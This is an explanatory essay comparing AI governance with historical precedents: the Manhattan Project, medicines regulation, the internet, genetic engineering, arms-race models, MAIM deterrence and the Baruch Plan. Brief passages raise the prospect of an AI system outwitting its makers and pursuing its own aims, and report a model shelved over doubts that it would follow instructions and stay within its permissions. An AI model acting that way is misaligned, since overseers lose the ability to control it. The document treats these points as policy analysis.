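# Historical analogies for governing advanced AI: the atomic bomb, medicines, encryption and other comparisons

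## How historical comparisons are used in arguments about AI

People who argue about how governments should handle advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it to things governments have handled before, including nuclear weapons, medicines, encryption software, the internet and electricity. They usually have a policy in mind. For example, if AI resembles the atomic bomb, a government may want to build it first, but if it resembles a medicine, a regulator should see proof of safety before anyone sells it.

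The US government says the urgency and ambition of its Genesis Mission match those of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The mission joins AI, supercomputers and national laboratories to speed up scientific research. According to 虎嗅网's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, the White House has committed more than $5 billion to the programme, and in July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from over 5,000 applications.

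Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, compares AI to medicines. He wants an approval system for AI like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). In an interview relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网 (2026, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*), Hinton said that a company cannot simply put a new drug on the market. It has to convince the FDA first, which he said costs around a billion dollars, and he said AI should face at least that.

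The state was a sponsor in one of these precedents and a gatekeeper in the other. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, prefers a third precedent. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes a July 2026 essay in which he proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

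The United States has so far adopted only half of the medicine model, because its system for reviewing AI models before release lacks the source of a medicines regulator's power, which is the ability to refuse approval. An executive order of June 2026 asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most capable models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The review is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

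A comparison class is the group of past technologies or goods to which someone likens AI to draw a lesson. Much of the disagreement over AI policy is about which class to use. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She notes that analysts have also compared AI to electricity. Electricity belongs to a different class, general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy and keep improving.

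### The AI side of the comparison

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Compute means the chips and processing time used to train or run it. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND (Vermeer 2024), contrasts AI development with nuclear weapons programmes. Outsiders can track the fissile material, test explosions and delivery systems that a weapons programme produces, whereas the weights, code and user interfaces that AI development produces are all digital.

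A developer that releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, has no practical way to recall the copies. A rival can also copy some of a stronger model's abilities without its weights by training its own model on the stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation. Open-weight models became a political fight in the summer of 2026, when the Trump administration considered limiting them. The chipmaker Nvidia organised an open letter in their defence. OpenAI and Google signed it late, and Anthropic had not signed by the end of July, according to Masnick, who wrote about it on the blog Techdirt with little sympathy for Anthropic.

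A frontier model is one of the most capable models existing at a given time. Some writers also include danger in the definition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), following earlier work, uses "frontier AI" to mean highly capable models that could put public safety at severe risk. The first definition is safer because it leaves open whether the most capable models are dangerous.

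### How to test an analogy

An argument from analogy has a simple form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) lays out with a source S, the familiar case, and a target T, the new one:

1. S and T are alike in some respects that we know about.
2. S also has feature Q.
3. So T probably has Q too, or something close to it.

The conclusion of an argument from analogy never follows with certainty. To judge how much support it has, one can list the likenesses between the historical case and AI, the differences, and the facts about the historical case that may or may not hold for AI. John Maynard Keynes named these the positive, negative and neutral analogy in 1921. In a policy argument, the conclusion is a lesson such as "inspection will catch cheats". It starts in the third list because nobody yet knows whether it holds for AI.

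Counting similarities against differences doesn't show whether an analogy supports its conclusion, because a similarity can be real but irrelevant to that conclusion. For example, the relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as the relation "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often stay together, but nobody infers from this that congruent line segments do too.

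The test is therefore whether the similarities are relevant to the inferred feature, Q. The philosopher Mary Hesse set three requirements in 1966: observable similarities between the two cases; a causal link, in the source case, between the shared features and Q; and no known difference in the causally relevant features. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first requirement is too narrow because many important arguments in mathematics and physics start from a shared form alone. In psychology, Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, similarly defines analogy as a match between systems of relations, whether or not the elements resemble each other. A comparison between data centres and uranium plants therefore depends on whether controlling data centres would hold back an AI programme as controlling uranium plants holds back a bomb programme.

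Scientists don't always need to meet Hesse's causal condition. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, guessed that pointed metal would also attract lightning, and called for an experiment. He knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to pointed metal, but he could test his guess. Governments cannot rerun the history of the atomic bomb, so policy arguments based on it need a causal explanation to provide much of the support that Franklin could get from an experiment.

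One example is the argument that AI should be governed as lightly as the early internet was. In Vermeer's account, the US government paid for the first research, was an early customer, handed the backbone network to private firms in 1995 and left technical standards to open, private bodies of engineers. The analogy would imply that the government should fund AI and otherwise not intervene.

AI and the internet are both information technologies with non-physical end products, and both developed mainly around civilian uses with little public control. The main difference is that nobody saw overt risks to human safety or national security when the internet began, whereas people have associated AI with such risks from the start. One unknown is whether AI developers, some of them in rival states, would keep to shared norms as the internet's engineers did.

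The government's hands-off approach to the internet worked because early mistakes endangered few people and the engineers already agreed on openness. The product's non-physical character had little to do with it. Some uses of AI are riskier, so the first reason does not apply to them. The lesson therefore holds only for uses that pose little danger to anyone, and Vermeer likewise keeps the internet model for AI that poses minimal risks. Even there, the government loses some influence. For example, the engineers' standards body once turned down a US request to alter internet protocols to ease lawful access to communications.

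### Four technologies side by side

The internet is one of four cases in the RAND study. Vermeer chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering because influential people were already proposing to borrow from their governance, and because the four differ so much from one another. His judgements on the features that matter most for governance are these:

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
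|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use (civilian and military or harmful) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets open to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Some entries apply only to a particular period. The "no" for dual use under genetic engineering describes policy in the mid-1970s, and the "no" for risk under the internet describes the internet's early years.

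The four histories share three themes. One is that governance lasts only while the people involved agree on norms. Genetic engineering offers examples of both strong and weak agreement. In the early 1970s scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, feared that altered microbes might cause cancer in people, and voluntarily halted certain experiments. The halt held everywhere until 1975, when about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work under restrictions. Agreement over editing human embryos was much weaker, because the dispute involved far more people and was about ethics as well as laboratory safety. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first babies with edited genomes, which broke his country's regulations. Other researchers had known about his work but had not stopped him.

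The second theme is that governments control physical things far more easily than knowledge or software. The third is that public bodies and private developers have to work together on any technology with major consequences, whether they planned to or not.

Vermeer then matches precedents to kinds of AI. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor, something like the nuclear system may suit it. If it is dangerous but widely accessible, he points to genetic engineering as a model and warns against repeating what governments did with encryption. The match with genetic engineering is the weakest by his own evidence. Strict rules already covered the cell cultures and human subjects that geneticists worked with, and geneticists broadly agreed that the risks were real. Widely accessible AI would have neither existing rules of that kind nor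 that agreement. Vermeer notes that a moratorium on AI development proposed in 2023 failed at once, and that many of its signatories ignored it.

### When the two technologies are not much alike

Critics of the nuclear comparison usually point out that the bomb is one narrow kind of weapon and was made by states, while AI has uses almost everywhere and is made by companies. Hatz replies that this criticism does not address most of what scholars do with the comparison.

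Her evidence is a review of 43 works. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. A work qualified if it was mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She left out those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, and those that recommended nothing. The 43 fall into four problem areas:

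- the early years of a transformative technology, such as the period between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945
- international security and strategy, including races and deterrence
- international institutions and agreements
- domestic safety regulation, where authors look to nuclear power plants more than to weapons

Across these areas, Hatz finds three uses of the nuclear comparison that do not depend on close similarity. First, the nuclear field can supply concepts. Stafford and colleagues, for instance, combined the security dilemma of an arms race with the economics of a patent race and found that spending on safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. Second, nuclear history can supply warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic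 energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. For the same reason, other countries could reject an AI treaty that locked in one country's lead. Third, nuclear history can make bold options respectable. Because statesmen once seriously discussed an international monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities, a similar proposal for AI is harder to dismiss.

The reply is a good one, though it proves less than it may seem to. A work had to draw on nuclear history for a lesson to enter the sample, so it is no surprise that the sample is full of lessons. Warnings also need more likeness than Hatz's argument suggests. The Baruch Plan warns us about AI only if rivals would resent a locked-in lead for the same reason, and that is an ordinary analogy with a narrower shared feature. (Whether any of these uses leads to better decisions is a separate, empirical question.)

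None of the three uses justifies copying institutions. Someone who proposes an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that inspects civil nuclear programmes, is claiming that a mechanism will work a second time, which requires the features that made it work to be present in both cases. Hatz accepts this. Many of the works she reviewed conclude that it would be a mistake simply to copy an existing institution, because software is diffuse and changes quickly, private companies dominate the field, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement on the danger. Several recommend borrowing separate functions from several bodies instead, in which case each function has to meet the same requirement.

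### Comparisons hidden in names

Many comparisons are never presented as arguments. Matthijs Maas collected 55 of them in *AI is Like…*, a survey for the Institute for Law & AI, and noted what each brings to a policymaker's attention. He sorted them by whether they concern what AI is (a brain, an alien, a black box), how it works (an agent, a pattern-matcher), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a legal person), what it does (a weapon, a judge, the new electricity) or what side effects it has (a pollutant, a driver of catastrophe). Openness seems natural if AI is described as a field of science. If it is described as a product, product-safety law seems to cover it already, although that law may miss dangers that arise while a model is still in development. Only a few of the 55 are historical precedents. Research on AI metaphors has grown since the survey, and Making Science Public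 (2025), a blog on science communication, counted dozens of new papers within about a year.

In court, the choice of analogy can affect whether a company is liable for what its chatbot writes. American law shields online services from liability for content that their users post. A company may get some of that protection if a judge likens its chatbot to a search engine, but not if the judge sees the chatbot as a creator of content.

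Official terms can also shape how people think about AI, much as comparisons do. Research cited by LawAI found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by human-like performance, which may turn their attention towards future threats. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the official term "Artificial Intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented under the words "Ushering in Super Intelligence". Maas suggests asking which features a metaphor emphasises, which it hides, how else the same features could be described, and what regulation follows, rather than looking for the correct metaphor. Asking these questions helps to identify comparisons that people make without noticing, which the three lists can miss.

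### Five properties on which the precedents differ

Disputes over which precedent fits AI repeatedly involve the same five properties, and no single precedent matches AI on all of them.

The first point of comparison is how hard a technology is to copy, because secrecy and export limits depend on it. Someone who steals a bomb design still has to build a factory, whereas someone who steals an AI model's weights has a finished product and needs only the compute to run it.

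Another point of comparison is whether the technology has a physical bottleneck, a material input that few can make and inspectors can find. Fissile material is the standard example, and the proposed equivalent for AI is advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, defend the reasoning behind controlling chips but concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation.

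How visible a danger is affects both political agreement and any rule that requires proof of safety. Hiroshima made the bomb's effects plain to everyone. In 2024 Vermeer judged that scenarios of AI catastrophe still lacked comparable detail. But tests can reveal some problems before release. In October 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) reported that OpenAI had shelved its newest model over doubts about whether the model would follow users' instructions and stay within its permissions.

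The cases also differ in who owns the technology. Governments owned the early nuclear programmes and could classify them by decree. Private companies lead in AI, as they do in medicines, so governments have to regulate them, buy from them or bargain with them.

The last property is the range of uses. A regulator can ask whether a drug works for a specific disease, and a treaty can ban a specific weapon. But AI can write software, answer patients' questions and help plan attacks, so a rule on the technology applies to all three uses unless policymakers find a way to distinguish them.

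## The atomic bomb: racing to build it first

People who want a government to develop advanced AI as fast as possible often cite the wartime Manhattan Project. They expect AI to become a decisive weapon that a hostile state will build if nobody else builds it first, so they conclude that a democracy must do so.

### The case for being first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024. He expected AI to take over AI research within a few years and then improve rapidly to superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost every mental task. He argued that a lead of even a year or two in superintelligence would let a country invent weapons its rivals had no defence against. He thought China would try hard to catch up and could do so by stealing secrets from poorly guarded American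 companies, so he predicted that the US government would take over the companies' work before the decade ended. He also argued that a lead would make the work safer, because a country that is comfortably ahead can use part of its lead to solve safety problems.

Officials soon used the same precedent. Gibbons quotes the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 urged it to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to obtain advanced AI. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

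The White House likens the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy presents it as a push for scientific discovery, but Scoles (2026), in *Genesis is sold as AI for science*, reported that its first public challenges point towards nuclear weapons. Commentators have also used the comparison, as in Malmgren's *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project* (2026). But Genesis is not the project the Commission asked for, because private companies still build the frontier models.

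Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make a similar argument against treaties in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They start from the premise that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which they say is why the United States, China and other countries are investing so much in it.

The case for racing depends on four claims:

- AI will give its first owner a decisive advantage.
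- A rival is able and determined to build it.
- The winner will be able to control what it has built.
- The lead will last long enough to be of use.

### What the Manhattan Project was

The US Army took over the bomb programme in 1942 and handed it to a civilian commission at the start of 1947. The programme cost about $2 billion by the end of the war and employed more than 120,000 people at its peak in 1944. In its most expensive year, it used about 0.4% of American GDP. The same share today would be more than $100 billion a year, far more than the roughly $5 billion committed to Genesis.

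The government owned the factories and laboratories, although companies such as DuPont built and operated some of them under contract. The programme had one military product, the atomic bomb. Its scientists tested one in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and American aircraft dropped two on Japan the following month.

AI development differs in both respects. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count 51 notable machine-learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. AI companies also have to sell their products widely to pay for the next ones, so rivals can buy access and study them. A government could still start its own secret project, but it would begin with most of the expertise outside its control.

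Even people who accept the precedent disagree about its lesson. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) attributes the project's success to talent and steady research funding. On that reading, a country could follow the example without a crash programme, by funding universities and welcoming foreign scientists.

### How a race can cause a disaster

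The usual worry about racing is race dynamics, the pressure on competitors to cut caution because another may get there first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of that pressure. It works like this:

- Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*.
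- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts every team.
- A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* stands for enmity. If *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

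The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about one another.

Suppose two teams have complete enmity (*e* = 1) and capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0, and that *µ* = 2. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, each thinks it has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety slightly would raise a team's chance of winning, but it would also raise the chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain never exceeds the loss, so both teams choose complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

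If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, in equilibrium each sets *s* at half its capability. The stronger team sets *s* at 0.7 and wins, with a 30% risk of disaster.

If both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows it is only 0.4 ahead. At any safety level above 0.4, its rival could overtake it by dropping enough precautions. So the leader cuts its safety to 0.4, where the rival cannot get ahead even with no precautions, and the risk of disaster becomes 60%.

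Those figures are for one pair of teams. Averaged over all the capabilities that chance might produce, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for *µ* = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

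In this model, more competitors and more enmity raise the risk. Knowing each other's capabilities also raises it when the teams are close, but can lower it when they are far apart. For example, if two teams had capabilities of 1.9 and 0.7, a leader that knew both figures would take complete precautions because its rival could not catch up, while a leader that knew only its own would still accept a 5% risk.

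This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's claim that a large lead improves safety, but it does not show that racing produces a large lead. The teams in the model get their capabilities by chance and can pull further ahead only by cutting precautions. In reality, a country can also spend more to get ahead, but its rival can do the same.

The harm from information also depends on the model's rule that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, assume instead that a larger lead makes victory more likely but not certain. They find that making capabilities public is usually safer than keeping them private, because countries that discover a wide gap compete less. The exception is a highly decisive race, in which a slight lead almost settles the outcome. Someone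 who believes that superintelligence will be decisive therefore has more reason than others to worry about a close race in which both sides can see each other's progress.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) concentrates on the country that is behind. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The danger comes from a capable laggard that intensely fears its rival, because it may gamble on the technology while it is still behind. The leader's safety therefore depends partly on how threatening it looks, and a programme that declares dominance as its aim could provoke the gamble its planners fear.

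Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but exposed them to a private risk. Players who were ahead tended to choose the unsafe option less often, while falling behind kept players taking risks. Players also took more risks after their opponent had done so. But the game was simple, and nobody has measured enmity or relative capability for the United States and China in the units the models use. The models explain how a race could cause a disaster, but governments can't use them to estimate how likely one is.

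### The race against Germany

The Manhattan Project grew out of fear of a German bomb. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Many of the physicists who later worked for the Allies had studied or taught in Germany and knew how good its scientists were.

In 1940 two physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote a memorandum on a possible atomic bomb. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, quotes it from Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb. Frisch and Peierls thought the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use because it would kill so many civilians. But they also thought that no shelter could protect people against a German bomb, so the best response was to threaten Germany with a similar weapon. This was an argument for deterrence, which requires a country to have the weapon in time to threaten retaliation, but not to have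 it first.

Germany never came close to building a bomb. Early in 1942 the German army concluded that nuclear research would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the work. That June the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who afterwards supported only modest research on a reactor. The United States was launching its full-scale effort in the same months. In November 1944 the Allies learned how little Germany had done, when an intelligence mission found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg.

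Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist on the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, had joined the work only because he feared a German bomb. He left after learning in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned theirs, but almost nobody followed him. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that the most common reason colleagues gave him for staying was scientific curiosity, and that others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan. In July 1945, Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American programme, and about 70 other scientists petitioned the president to restrict the bomb's use, but the bombings went ahead.

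Critics of racing emphasize this. An opinion article on the news site Common Dreams argues that the Nazi threat had largely subsided by the time the project was under way. In Trager and his co-authors' terms, the Allies overestimated a rival and so may have invested too much in speed. A defender of the project can reply that nobody in Washington could have known this in 1942, and that letting Hitler have the only bomb would have been far worse than wasting $2 billion. That is a good reason for starting the project, but it does not explain why work continued at full speed after November 1944. In the race models, a leader that discovers it is far ahead becomes more careful. The Manhattan Project kept its pace because by then its leaders had other uses for the bomb, including ending the war with Japan.

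There is far better evidence of China's AI effort than the Allies had of Germany's bomb effort, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish capable models that anyone can test. Those models are weaker evidence of whether the Chinese state is trying to build superintelligence for military dominance, which the case for a crash programme depends on. A government that starts such a programme because of a rival should therefore keep checking what the rival is doing, and should decide in advance what finding would make it slow down.

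### Why the scientists kept building

Besides fear of Germany, Tallarita found another motive in Rhodes's book, a sense that the bomb was inevitable. James Chadwick, who later led the British mission to the Manhattan Project, realised in the spring of 1941 that some country would build it sooner or later. He began taking sleeping pills, and 28 years later he said he had taken them every night since.

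National prestige also mattered to governments. Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat who worked to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, found that states resented being told that other countries' security justified having the bomb but theirs did not. Some people who understood the danger also found it hard to believe. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever controlled atomic energy could destroy the earth, but he did not think this likely.

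Tallarita hears the same reasons from AI developers today and concludes that superintelligence, if it is feasible, will very probably be built. The parallel in motives is convincing, but the conclusion is too strong. A history of the people who built the bomb will be full of reasons for building it. Germany had excellent physicists and a two-year head start on the American crash programme, and its army still decided the effort was not worthwhile. Building the bomb depended on a few governments' decisions about money, even though it looked inevitable to Chadwick.

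Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws the opposite lesson, that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy responsibility. But that influence seems limited. Rotblat's resignation did not delay the bomb, and neither did a petition with 70 names once the weapon was nearly ready. If scientists can stop a project at all, they probably have to act together and early.

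### Would the winner's lead be decisive?

America's atomic monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949. In *A Cold War Model for AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt (2025) use this to argue that a lead in AI would also give way to a balance between rivals. Still, being first let the United States use the bomb without fear of retaliation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby points out that atomic bombs have been dropped only while one country had a monopoly, and suggests that somewhat stronger Chinese AI might even be stabilising.

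Supporters of racing answer that a lead in AI could grow, unlike the lead in atomic weapons. A sufficiently capable AI could speed up work on its successor, which a bomb cannot do. Whether such a lead would be decisive depends largely on nuclear weapons, since a country that can still destroy its rival's cities is hard to dominate.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes seriously the threat that AI poses to deterrence. Deterrence works only if each side's weapons can survive a first strike. Military planners have long considered how to destroy an enemy's weapons before it can fire them, and AI might help them do it. 80,000 Hours' *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026) describes two ways AI could help: finding and destroying all the weapons at once, or disabling the systems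 that command them.

A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that neither is likely to be easy. The United States divides its arsenal among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, keeps the locations of many weapons secret and does not connect the weapons to a network. Better sensors cannot recover a submarine's engine noise if the sea has scattered it. The commentary does not rule the danger out, because advanced AI might still attack the systems that transmit launch orders. But an attacker would need to be confident that almost no weapons would survive, and it could not test the plan beforehand.

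The race may also have no single moment of victory. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, disputes the idea of a contest with one finish line and one winner, which the model of Armstrong and colleagues also assumes. The essays in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether AI as able as people across most mental work would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive abilities within more people's reach. If it mainly spread those abilities, being first would offer little protection.

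### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some people who accept that superintelligence would be decisive think this is a reason not to race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They model the name on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

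The reasoning is that a state sees a rival's superintelligence project as a threat, because the rival might dominate that state or might lose control of the AI. The state therefore watches the project. If the project comes too close to success, the state disrupts it, by covert sabotage or cyberattack if possible and by physical attack as a last resort. The rival expects this, so it does not make the attempt.

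| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state tries to deter | A nuclear attack | An attempt to build superintelligence |
| Threat | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage, cyberattack or physical attack |
| Time of response | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the state must detect | Missiles or explosions | Progress inside a research project |
| What could upset the balance | A first strike that destroys the other side's weapons | Projects too secure to sabotage |

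The most important difference is timing. Nuclear deterrence succeeds if nobody ever acts, and a state knows when it has been attacked. Under MAIM, a state has to act on an estimate of what a rival is about to achieve, so Israel's 1981 air strike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor is a closer nuclear parallel than the Cold War balance.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a system would need clear red lines that both sides can monitor, and each side would have to believe that the other is able and willing to carry out its threat. AI projects would also have to be secure enough to keep their models from criminals and terrorists, yet open enough for a rival state to observe and sabotage.

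An essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point doubts that rivals could tell when superintelligence had arrived. After the Soviet test of 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, but some senior American officials still refused to believe the evidence. Superintelligence would leave no such particles, its arrival might be gradual, and even its developers might be slow to recognise it.

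*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is better than racing because both sides would slow down together, whereas a state in a race wants to slow its rival while speeding itself up. But it also identifies serious dangers in deterrence. Attacks on AI projects could escalate into war. If projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that would be very unstable.

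Hendrycks and his co-authors deny that they are encouraging attacks. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, much as Cold War analysts described mutual destruction without wanting nuclear war, and they suggest ways to make that situation stable. This answers the moral complaint, but a state that detects too little may still strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, and either mistake would weaken the deterrent.

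### Objections to the Manhattan Project comparison

The historian Adam Tooze thinks the comparison misses the economics of AI. In a *Financial Times* column of October 2026, which Al Bayan published in Arabic, he describes the Manhattan Project as a model of state-led industrial policy, whereas AI came out of private companies that had built search engines and advertising systems. Those companies paid for it from their own cash at first, then turned to Wall Street as costs rose. AI's leading figures are businesspeople with large conflicts of interest, so when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risk, people suspected them of seeking rules that would protect their own position.

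Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, cites a colleague's observation that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. He also finds comparisons to the nuclear arms race too comforting, because the people who make them know that humanity survived it.

Private companies also profited from the nuclear race. Tooze himself cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on it between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars, and notes that contractors worked to keep the money coming. Private ownership of AI does not refute the claim that a rival state would gain from being first, but it does make stopping harder. Roosevelt could have ended the bomb programme with an order, whereas a president who wanted to halt AI development would have to contend with companies, their investors and everyone whose savings depend on them.

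Gibbons quotes a different objection from two experts in *Foreign Affairs*, who write that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful and improvable technology. Governments kept their bombs, but AI companies give the public access to their models, and users may later cause harm with them. This is a strong objection to comparing today's AI industry to the Manhattan Project, but a weaker one if the comparison is with a secret government AI project, which would not have to release anything. Such a project would, however, give up the sales that now pay for AI development.

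A harder problem for the racing argument is controlling the technology itself. As the Modern War Institute essay observes, nuclear security means controlling people, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. The atomic bomb's builders could hand it over knowing it would not pursue aims of its own. If the winner of an AI race cannot control its system, finishing first gives it no advantage over the loser.

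Gibbons sees one use for the nuclear comparison, showing the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and members of Congress have proposed limits on that power. The heads of AI companies likewise decide when to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. She wants to give the US government time to deal with these threats. A Manhattan Project for AI would move the decisions from company heads to the state, but state ownership does not by itself spread power among more people, as the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons shows.

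## Nuclear inspection and treaties: international control

People who want an international agreement on AI usually cite the control of nuclear technology as a precedent. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and international inspectors regularly visit nuclear plants in countries that distrust one another. Advocates argue that if rival governments could bring one dangerous dual-use technology under inspection, they can do the same with AI.

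The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on putting their own nuclear programmes under international control, but they later agreed on a system for inspecting other countries.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its leading scientific adviser. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the plan the committee finished that March. The committee thought inspection alone would not work, because a country could run a lawful plant and secretly use it for weapons. It proposed a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. Any national uranium mine would then be a violation in itself. The Authority would spread its plants among countries,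 so that no state would hold them all if the system collapsed.

According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), the committee also wanted the Authority to do its own advanced research. The committee feared that an agency that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, took a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He told delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Under his plan, no country could use its Security Council veto to block punishment for a violation. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

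Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, the veto would remain, and each state would punish violators under its own laws. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

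The order of the steps was a large part of the problem. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only American ignorance of its scientific progress and uranium supplies to bargain with. Baruch was asking it to disclose this information before the United States decided whether to proceed. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if, for example, China had to disclose all its data centres before the United States relaxed any limits on chip exports.

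Inspection also created a conflict between transparency and security. Inspectors with enough access to reassure the United States would have learned enough to help it plan an attack on Soviet plants. Neither government wanted a deal very much. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, and Stalin had been fully committed to a Soviet bomb since August 1945.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved international control. They think success would have required a much larger change, such as equal military power or a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status. They also warn that this is a single case, so we can learn more from why it failed than from the fact that it failed.

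### The agency and the treaty

By the 1950s uranium had proved much more common than people had believed, so an international body could no longer realistically own every mine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which grew out of President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace proposal, opened in 1957 with the narrower job of inspecting nuclear activities while leaving them under national control.

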